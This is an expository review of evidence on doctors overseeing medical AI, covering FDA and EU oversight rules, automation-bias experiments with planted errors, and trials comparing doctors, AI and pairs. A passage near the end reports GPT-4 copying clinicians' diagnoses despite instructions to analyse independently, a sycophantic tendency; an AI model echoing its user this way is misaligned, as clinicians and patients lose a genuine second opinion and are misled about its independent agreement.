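If clinicians catch few errors, a safety test that assumes they will catch them makes a tool look safer than it is. Price proposes testing independent systems with minimal clinician involvement, which would avoid this problem. After a product goes on sale, experts would audit random samples of its work. Price expects independent systems to widen access to care because they would need less funding.

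ChestLink, a chest X-ray system approved in Europe, works alone on a narrow task. According to *Beyond autonomy* (Bagci, 2026), it has a sensitivity of 99.9% and reports 36.4% of normal X-rays without a radiologist. If half of a hospital's X-rays were normal, the system would clear about 182 of every 1,000, saving radiologists less than a fifth of the reading, and would miss about one abnormality in every 2,000 X-rays. Other systems act alone on riskier tasks, including one in a Utah pilot that handles prescriptions.

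It is difficult to show that a system is safe for everyone it will be used on. Price notes that the racial make-up of the datasets was disclosed for fewer than 5% of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. A system with excellent average results could therefore perform poorly for some groups, with no doctor there to notice. Random audits would also have to be large. In the X-ray example, about 1 in 365 cleared images is abnormal, so an audit of 300 cleared images could easily find none.

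### Trials come first, or the AI stays a teammate

A more cautious answer is to treat AI like a new drug and not use it widely until trials show that it helps patients. This would spare doctors from supervising tools that may have no benefit. A tool's accuracy in a laboratory cannot show whether it helps patients, because the outcome in a clinic also depends on how doctors respond to its advice.

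Bagci makes a related case for AI as a teammate that gathers data, finds patterns and writes documents, while clinicians supply judgement, oversight and accountability. One of his examples is AMIE, a diagnostic system from Google that did better than primary care physicians on 30 of 32 criteria for diagnostic conversations. The test used text only, with unlimited time and no real patients. Bagci also objects that AMIE cannot prescribe drugs or order tests, but this limit on what it is allowed to do is not evidence about how well it would do those tasks.

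Bagci's stronger evidence comes from a Stanford experiment on combining AI agents. A diagnostic system built from the best-performing agent for each subtask was 67.7% accurate, while one built from weaker but better-integrated agents reached 77.4%. The experiment involved only AI agents, but it gives reason to doubt that a good doctor and a good tool will automatically make a good team. Bagci wants regulators to evaluate the clinician and the AI together, including how they fit into the clinic's work.

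If the tool would have helped patients, waiting for trials delays that help. The developer may also replace the tested version before a long trial ends. Calling the AI a teammate does not by itself solve the checking problem, because the clinician is still responsible for oversight. Bagci considers autonomy suitable for low-risk, high-volume classification, such as clearing normal X-rays, but not for complex, high-stakes decisions. His view on simple tasks is therefore fairly close to Price's.

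### What the American rules require

Neither the American nor the European rules require a doctor to approve each output of a medical AI tool. They are narrower than the blanket clinician review that Toro-Tobon attributes to the FDA, EU and WHO.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision support tools escape regulation as medical devices. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, software has to meet four conditions:

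1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

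The thyroid tool does not meet the first condition, so it is a regulated device. Software that gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals is also a device.

The fourth condition comes closest to clinician review, but it applies to the software, so a product can meet it even if the doctor reads none of the information provided. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data they used and how well it performed in validation studies. The software should also flag problems with the individual patient's data, such as missing values.

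Software for urgent decisions fails the condition because the FDA thinks clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning. The agency also notes that automation bias increases under time pressure. It treats a tool as a device if the tool predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, but intends not to enforce the device rules against a comparable tool that predicts longer-term risk. Yet a doctor with a full waiting room may also lack time to review advice that isn't urgent.

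The 2026 guidance is more lenient than the 2022 version it replaced. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support CDS Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the old version, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the law. The FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An example is a tool that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) connects the change to the administration's emphasis on deregulation. The change may make review harder, because a doctor who sees only one option has to think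 of the alternatives without help.

The current text, dated 29 January 2026, replaces one issued on 6 January. The FDA lists it as final, but its recommendations, like those in other FDA guidance, are not legally binding.

### What the European rules require

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the AI Act's provision on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though knowing about a bias does not necessarily prevent it.

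Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is much stricter about software that identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control. The EU's lawmakers chose not to require people to verify individual outputs from medical AI.

Article 14 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The timetable is now:

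| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where existing product law protects people equally well, so that duties under the AI Act, including Article 14, can be limited |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules start for a list of sensitive uses, such as biometric identification |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products, including medical devices |
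| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A medical AI product already on sale before August 2028 is exempt from Article 14 until its developer significantly changes its design, unless the product is intended for public authorities. Some tools could therefore remain in private clinics for years without having to comply.

The rules may change again before they take effect. MedTech Europe, an industry association, reports that the European Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements into the laws for particular products. The Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping medical devices under both sets of rules and prevailed. But the European Commission (2025) has proposed revising the medical device laws. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), this would make those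 laws the primary framework for AI devices.

Opponents fear that patients would lose protection. When Parliament considered a similar change earlier in the year, Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued that AI devices would keep their "high-risk" label but no longer face the meaningful obligations that come with it. Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports that Parliament's health committee has now adopted its position on the device laws. TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection companies, warns that the committee's exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

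### The facts that would decide between the answers

People who disagree about responsibility could still agree on much of this if they knew the answers to some factual questions:

- What share of a tool's errors do clinicians catch at their normal working speed? If they catch few, reviewing every output costs a lot of time and protects few patients.
- When a doctor and an AI disagree, how often does the doctor settle the matter correctly? If doctors do worse than the AI on those cases, letting them override it makes care worse on average.
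- Can better design, training or feedback from hospitals raise the share of errors that doctors catch, without taking up the time the tool saves?
- Can a tool recognise the cases it is likely to get wrong? If so, letting it handle the rest alone is much safer.
- Do good results in tests carry over to working clinics? The less they do, the stronger the case for waiting for trials.

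## Experiments in which the AI was made to err

To measure what share of an AI tool's errors doctors catch, researchers have to know which outputs are wrong, and hospital records often don't show this. Many researchers therefore choose cases with a known answer, show doctors advice that supposedly comes from an AI, and deliberately make some of it wrong without telling the doctors which.

Planting errors reduces the number of cases a study needs. A radiologist sees 12 errors in 40 scans if 30% of the advice is wrong, but would have to read about 600 scans to see as many from a tool that errs 2% of the time. Researchers can also give some doctors right advice and others wrong advice on the same case, so that any difference in their answers must come from the advice.

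### Radiologists, family doctors and hospital clinicians

An early pilot study, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), asked general practitioners to diagnose skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. Correct advice on everyday cases raised diagnostic accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8%. Wrong advice lowered it by 24 percentage points, yet the doctors became slightly more confident in their decisions. Doctors who accept bad advice may therefore see no need for a second opinion.

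In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
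| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not tell how differently its radiologists would handle an error. The table compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, so part of each drop may come from losing the help of right suggestions. A rating in the wrong category also doesn't always change what happens to the patient.

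Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), in which nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the brain's arteries. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 63.3% of these scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable with and without it. Each percentage is based on only 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that the AI's errors don't affect experts.

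In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI's predictions would help clinicians notice a bad model. McKnight's Senior Living reports that 457 clinicians read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They judged two cases alone and six with an AI's predictions, three of which came from a systematically biased model. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy rose by 4.4 points when clinicians saw the standard model's predictions with explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with the biased predictions, and explanations did not reduce the harm.

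The explanations revealed the bias to anyone who understood them. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that relied on low bone density in patients over 80, which was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Clinicians could still be fooled, which is evidence against the view, common among regulators, that they can supervise a tool if they can see the basis for its output. The FDA's fourth condition for unregulated decision support, for example, is based on this view.

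### Trained doctors and contrary evidence

Doctors who have studied AI also follow its wrong advice. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2026), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on LLMs, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary reference material and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the recommendations unaltered, and the other half got versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

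Three other physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group given advice with errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The second group's average includes the three cases in which the advice had no errors. If the errors lowered scores only on the other three cases, they lowered them by about 28 points.

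The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it can't distinguish doctors misled by the errors from doctors who only missed out on good advice. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped. Another trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, has since tested a warning signal on 72 physicians trained to use AI.

Doctors might do better if they could see what happened to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this on 223 people from an online survey platform who said they were physicians. Each treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. Participants decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

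The AI's labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered if they got the drug and 20% if they didn't, whatever their label. The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. At those recovery rates, about 65% of the first group and 48% of the second would get better, so the false label would lead to about five fewer recoveries among the 30 patients in the second group.

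In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for the highly sensitive and 47 for the rest, when the correct rating was zero.

The physicians' failure to reject the labels was partly excusable. A typical physician in the first experiment gave the drug to about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In groups that small, the recovery rates would differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time by chance, so a physician could not firmly conclude from the outcomes that the AI was wrong. The physicians also knew nothing about the disease, and Vinas and colleagues accept that following an outside system may be sensible in that case.

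Rating a useless drug as effective is harder to excuse, because 60 patients are enough to rule out an effect anywhere near that large. In both experiments, the ratings for "highly sensitive" patients were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. The physicians may have judged the drug by how many treated patients got better, without subtracting those who would have recovered anyway. They also left so few of these patients untreated that they had little to compare with.

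The physicians' opinion of the AI had no detectable effect on whom they treated, so asking doctors how reliable they find a tool may not reveal how they will use it. The problem may not be specific to AI, since Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without presenting the labels as the work of an AI.

### Obvious errors are easier to catch

Doctors did much better in a simulation at Imperial College London. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care physicians, one at a time, in a mock ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, first alone and then again after seeing doses supposedly recommended by an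 AI. For two of the six patients, the recommended doses were dangerously high or low.

The physicians then said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out. The 92% figure in the study's abstract also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A colleague would probably have stopped most of those doses, but physicians had wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any AI advice, so not every request shows that someone had noticed an error.

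The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. If a real system recommended unsafe doses 2% of the time and doctors reacted as they did in the simulation, they would stop about 28 safe recommendations and fewer than two unsafe ones out of every 100. This might not harm patients, because nobody knows the best doses for sepsis and the doctor's own choice may be just as good. But the tool loses much of its value if doctors reject its sound advice so often.

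Several features of the simulation made errors easier to catch. The unsafe doses were extreme, and the physicians had no time limit. Festor and colleagues had told them that the AI had done well on past data but that nobody had tested it prospectively. Being asked whether they would stop the recommendation may also have prompted the physicians to think about danger.

Eye-tracking data from 19 of the physicians suggest how they caught the errors. They looked at the AI's screen more often when its recommended dose was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back to the chart and the monitor. They had already chosen a dose, so they probably saw that the AI's dose was far from their own. This would also partly account for why explanations did so little for Jabbour's clinicians.

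The acting nurse then tried to persuade each physician to change their decision about one unsafe recommendation. Two of the 38, both junior, had decided to stop it but gave in.

Errors in ordinary text are less obvious than an extreme dose. Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors research centre at the US hospital group MedStar Health, said in 2026 that 75% of physicians in simulations missed an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026) quotes the remark without giving the number of physicians, the kind of error or the time they had. A spoken figure is weaker evidence than a published experiment, but this one concerns a task that some physicians already use AI for, whereas the Imperial system was fictional.

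### Two rates of appropriate reliance

Advice can raise a doctor's overall accuracy while talking the doctor out of some right answers. To see both effects, researchers record the doctor's answer before and after the advice. They then look at the cases in which either the doctor or the AI was right at first, but not both. A framework by Schemmer and colleagues defines two rates:

relative AI reliance = cases where the doctor switches to the AI's right answer / all cases where the doctor was wrong at first and the AI was right

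relative self-reliance = cases where the doctor keeps their own right answer / all cases where the doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong

Ideally, the rates of AI reliance and self-reliance would both be 100%. A doctor who always follows the AI has an AI reliance of 100% and a self-reliance of 0%, and a doctor who never changes an answer has the reverse. Under-reliance on the AI lowers AI reliance, and over-reliance lowers self-reliance.

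*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both rates with CORA, an LLM-based tool that looks up medical sources and cites them. The researchers asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. For each question, the physicians first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and gave a final answer. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (12.5%), and these errors were its own rather than planted by the researchers.

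The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They switched to CORA's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and it was right (an AI reliance of 64.3%), and kept their own answer in 31 of the 48 cases where they were right and it was wrong (a self-reliance of 64.6%). Although the two rates are almost identical, the physicians gained 110 right answers and lost only 17, because CORA was right much more often than it was wrong. With a worse tool, physicians with the same two rates could have become less accurate.

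Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought that at least one citation supported CORA's answer:

| | Citation seemed to support the AI | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, AI right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, AI wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who saw no support for the AI's wrong answer nearly always resisted it, but those who thought a citation supported it gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. A cited passage can discuss the right disease and drug without showing that the answer is correct, and the physicians did not reliably notice when this happened.

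A supporting citation was still a good sign, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found one and on 65.8% of the others. But when an answer is wrong, the citation makes the error more convincing. An AI scribe that links each sentence to a recording could create a similar problem if doctors took the link as proof without listening.

It is uncertain whether the citations caused the physicians to give in. The physicians judged them after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage convincing because they already agreed with the answer. Chanda and colleagues also did not test a version of the tool without citations. They propose an experiment that varies citation quality separately from the correctness of the answer. With only 23 cases, the true resistance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

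### When errors are rare and the tool's own

A trial in lung pathology had a much lower error rate. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases with and without AI, four weeks apart and in random order. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. The AI displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of the 5,264 readings it assisted, or 2.3%.

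In 93 of those 120 readings (77.5%), the pathologist's diagnosis matched the wrong prediction, but in 81 of the 93, the same pathologist had also been wrong without the AI. Only 12 diagnoses were right without the AI and wrong with it, so the 77.5% is not as bad as the similar results with planted errors.

Wrong advice did little damage because it was rare and mostly concerned cases that the pathologists got wrong anyway. They were wrong without the AI in at least two thirds of the 120 readings with wrong advice, compared with 17% of readings overall. The limited damage doesn't show that they were unusually good at resisting bad advice. They reached the right diagnosis in 26 of the 120 readings. Even if they had been right without the AI in all 26, they kept a right answer in at most 26 of 38 cases, or 68%, close to the 65% for Chanda's physicians.

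Most of the remaining mistakes came from under-reliance. With the AI's help, the pathologists were 91.7% accurate and made about 440 wrong diagnoses. In roughly 340 of those, the AI had displayed the right answer. An experiment that measures only how often doctors follow wrong advice would miss this larger problem.

However, this trial's evidence on wrong advice is weak. If all eight pathologists saw the same prediction for each case, the 120 readings come from only 15 cases. The trial also compared two sessions held weeks apart, so some of the 12 diagnoses that got worse might have changed without any AI. Planting errors deliberately avoids both problems but creates others.

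### How planted errors differ from real ones

In experiments by Dratsch, Jabbour, Qazi, Festor and their colleagues, the doctors who saw errors received wrong advice from the AI 30% to 50% of the time. Error rates this high exaggerate the damage a tool would do overall. Jabbour's clinicians gained 4.4 points of accuracy with good predictions and lost 11.3 with biased ones. On those figures, a tool would lower average accuracy only if more than about 28% of its predictions were as bad as the biased ones. If 5% were, clinicians would still gain about 3.6 points.

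At the same time, frequent errors in an experiment probably inflate the share that doctors catch. A doctor who notices two absurd recommendations among the first ten will check the rest more carefully. If errors are rare, the same doctor may see none for weeks and stop checking. Similarly, Evans and colleagues found that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Some experiments start with correct advice to build confidence, but ten correct suggestions are a poor substitute for months of them. The Imperial physicians' 83% is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a working clinic.

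A wrong-advice rate of 30% is realistic for some tools, since most of the alarms from even an accurate screening tool can be false. The aneurysm experiment, in which the AI marked harmless features, resembles screening.

The choice of cases matters as much as the number of errors. When researchers plant errors in cases that doctors usually get right, the errors have more chances to turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In the lung trial, at most 39 of the 120 wrong predictions were shown to a pathologist who had been right without the AI. Planted errors can therefore make bad advice look more harmful than a real tool's mistakes would be.

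The errors planted in these experiments are also mostly errors of commission, such as a wrong diagnosis or dose, so the experiments probably provide little evidence about omissions. Omissions made up most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found in LLMs' advice.

The experimental setting can skew the results in either direction. Doctors in an experiment have no real patient to protect and often can't examine anyone or call a colleague, but they also don't have other patients waiting. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) counts simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses and concludes that the studies of harm from reliance on AI do not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

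That verdict is fair about the size of the effect, but the experiments are good evidence that the effect exists. Wrong advice lowered accuracy among family doctors, hospital clinicians and physicians with AI training, and Qazi's trial randomly assigned who received the errors. How many errors doctors miss depends on how visible and frequent the errors are, so a hospital can't apply a figure from one experiment to its own tool.

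A more realistic test would plant a few errors in a clinic's ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. If researchers altered one AI output in 50, a doctor who reviewed 20 a day would see about two planted errors in a five-day week. Fifty doctors would see about 100, enough for a rough estimate of the share they catch. Researchers could correct missed errors in time more easily in a draft note than in a dose that a nurse is about to give.

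## Experiments comparing the doctor, the AI and the two together

Experiments with planted errors show how bad advice affects doctors. They can't show whether a doctor's review makes decisions better overall, because the researchers choose how often the AI is wrong. To measure that, researchers have to score doctors alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases. The review is worthwhile if the pair does better than the AI alone, but if the pair does worse, the review takes time and makes decisions less accurate.

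### Why a pair can do worse than its better member

Take the earlier example of an AI that is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor who is right in 80, with unrelated mistakes. Both are right in 72 cases, only the AI in 18 and only the doctor in 8. If the doctor keeps every answer on which they agree, the result depends on the two rates of appropriate reliance:

cases the pair gets right = 72 + (18 × AI reliance) + (8 × self-reliance)

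In Chanda's dermatology experiment, the rates of accepting correct advice and of self-reliance were both about 65%. A doctor with those rates would get about 89 cases right, compared with 80 for the doctor alone and 90 for the AI alone. For the pair to beat the AI at the same self-reliance, the doctor would have to accept its correct advice more than 71% of the time.

Results from many fields fit this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments, most of them outside medicine. It measured differences in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. Pairs did 0.23 worse than the better of the two members. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which summarises these figures, pairs still did 0.64 better than people alone. When people were better than the AI,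 pairs did 0.46 better than the people alone, and when the AI was better, pairs did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. A tool that becomes better than doctors therefore moves into the group where human involvement tends to make results worse.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, updates the analysis. Pairs of a person and an AI beat people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 results. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, pairs did 0.35 worse than the better member alone. The results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular tool. The comparison with the better member is also slightly biased against pairs, because it uses whichever member scored higher, and some of those higher scores are due to luck.

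Combinations of humans and AI did better at creating content, according to MIT Sloan's account of the 2024 analysis. This may be encouraging for doctors who use AI to draft notes and messages, which is a more common use than diagnosis.

### The GPT-4 trials

The best-known medical result comes from Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. They gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases of real patients. All the physicians could use ordinary references, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

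The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. As Sánchez points out, this interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, and Goh and colleagues estimated that it scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. That estimate is imprecise (from 2 to 30 points) because GPT-4 answered each case only three times.

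All 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the tool. But for the "GPT-4 alone" results, the researchers had refined the instructions and entered each case in full, while the physicians got no training in how to question the tool. Poor questions are therefore one possible explanation for the gap. Physicians may also have held on to their first idea or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Sánchez notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

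AI helped more in a second trial by Goh and colleagues, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). In it, 92 physicians made treatment and testing decisions on five cases as they received information in stages. Those with GPT-4 scored 43.0% and those without it 35.7%, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it.

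Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but spent about two minutes longer on each case. Graders gave points for correct answers and deducted none for wrong ones, which favours long answers. Adjusting for length reduced the gain to 3.7 points. In a separate assessment of possible harm, 7.7% of the answers written with GPT-4 and 7.5% of those written without it could have caused severe harm. GPT-4 thus helped physicians think of more good actions but did not make their plans noticeably safer.

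It is unclear why GPT-4 helped in one trial and not in the other. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) suggests that the task, the available information, the scoring or the way physicians used the tool may explain the difference. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies of clinicians working with LLMs. Two of these had overall scores for diagnosis or treatment that could be compared, and the average gain was 4.9 points. But the researchers calculated that the effect in a new setting could range from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. They also found no overall time saving.

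### Radiologists who give the AI too little weight

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on why doctors fail to benefit from AI. Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the experiment about dividing cases between people and AI. In this study, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various diseases from chest X-rays. Sometimes they saw only the image, and sometimes they also had the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared their answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

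The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average accuracy, while seeing the clinical history did. The radiologists did move their estimates towards the AI's. This made them more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was unsure. The predictions also helped radiologists who were uncertain but lowered the accuracy of those who were confident.

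Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. One is giving the AI too little weight, which they call automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 50%, and the AI's prediction is new evidence that favours disease by 9 to 1. The right estimate is then 90%. In the kind of model they use, a radiologist who gives the evidence half its proper weight treats it as 3 to 1 (the square root of 9) and estimates 75%. That is too low but still closer to the right estimate than 50%, and they prove that automation neglect by itself cannot make AI assistance harmful.

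The other mistake is correlation neglect, which here means treating the radiologist's and the AI's readings as independent even though both come from the same X-ray. Suppose a radiologist is 80% sure of a disease because of a shadow (odds of 4 to 1), and the AI gives the same odds because of the same shadow. The radiologist should stay at 80%, but multiplying the odds gives 16 to 1, or 94%. Even if the radiologist gives the AI half weight, the odds become 8 to 1, or 89%. A radiologist can therefore give the AI too little weight and still be too confident.

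Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Many more cases should go to radiologists with AI if training could teach them to combine its predictions with their own judgment correctly. The experiment used a 2019 algorithm, so the best division of cases would probably differ with a current system. The study measured accuracy as agreement with other radiologists, because most of the diseases have no definitive test.

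### Whether the doctor or the AI should go first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to make GPT-4 better at working with clinicians. They instructed it to analyse each case independently and then produce a table combining its analysis with the clinician's. The table showed where the two agreed and disagreed and included comments on each diagnosis. Clinicians could then discuss the case with GPT-4.

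The trial included 70 clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine, and used the same six cases and scoring scheme as the 2024 trial. In one group, 27 clinicians saw the AI's opinion before giving their own. The other 43 first answered with ordinary references, then pasted the case and their responses into the AI and could revise their answers.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
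|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, treatment | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% |

The top row shows medians and the other rows show averages. Everett and colleagues give the AI's score when working alone as 87% in their results and 90% in their abstract.

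Clinicians did better with the AI whether they saw its opinion first or second, but neither group beat the AI alone. The AI's lead over both groups could be due to chance, since the researchers graded only 30 of its answers. The overall difference between the two groups could also be due to chance, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient.

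Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over the 2024 trial, in which ordinary GPT-4 had barely helped. The evidence for this is indirect, because no group in their trial used ordinary GPT-4 and their clinicians had more experience with AI than those in the 2024 trial. The 75% baseline also comes from the first answers of the group that saw the AI second, so some of that group's improvement may have come from looking at the case again.

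Doctors can change their minds when they see AI advice after reaching their own conclusions. After clinicians in the same group saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of an actor, either a white man or a Black woman, playing a patient with possible heart trouble. The physicians answered questions about the case, received GPT-4's advice and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the Black woman.

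The order also changed the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues took 29 cases from each group and checked how often the AI's list of diagnoses included all three that a clinician had proposed. When the AI had received the clinician's answers, its list included all three in 48% of cases. When it hadn't, its list included all three from clinicians working on the same cases only 3% of the time. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The AI had been instructed to complete its own analysis before considering the clinician's, but it evidently did not always do so.

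LLMs tend to agree with their users. This tendency, called sycophancy, may come from training them on answers that people rated highly. It makes an AI less useful as a second opinion, because its agreement means little if it has copied the doctor's answer. Doctors may not realise this. About 97% of the clinicians in the trial said that seeing the AI's recommendations increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Software can easily prevent the copying, at least in the first exchange, by withholding the doctor's answers until the AI has given its own.

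*Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 52 clinical studies. Clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones. AI often improved clinicians' performance, but the pair rarely achieved full complementarity, in which the strengths of each make up for the weaknesses of the other.

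Showing the AI's answer before the doctor decides isn't necessarily safer, even if it raises average accuracy. If the AI is usually right, doctors who see its answer early will follow it more often and score better. But the intensive-care physicians in the Imperial simulation probably noticed dangerous doses because they had already chosen their own. A hospital might reasonably show the AI's opinion first when a doctor is listing many possible diagnoses, where the main danger is forgetting one, and ask for the doctor's decision first when a single wrong number, such as a dose, could kill the patient.

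### Good advice that doctors leave out

Wu and colleagues tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4, in a randomised trial with 101 US physicians in general specialties such as family medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, 606 plans in total, from the set of consultation cases the researchers had tested LLMs on. For two cases the physicians could use only ordinary references, for two they could also chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any resource, including commercial AI products.

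The score combined two measures. Precision is the share of a plan's recommendations that specialists considered appropriate, and recall is the share of all the appropriate actions that the plan included. Both gave more weight to actions with more serious consequences. The combined score, called F1, is:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

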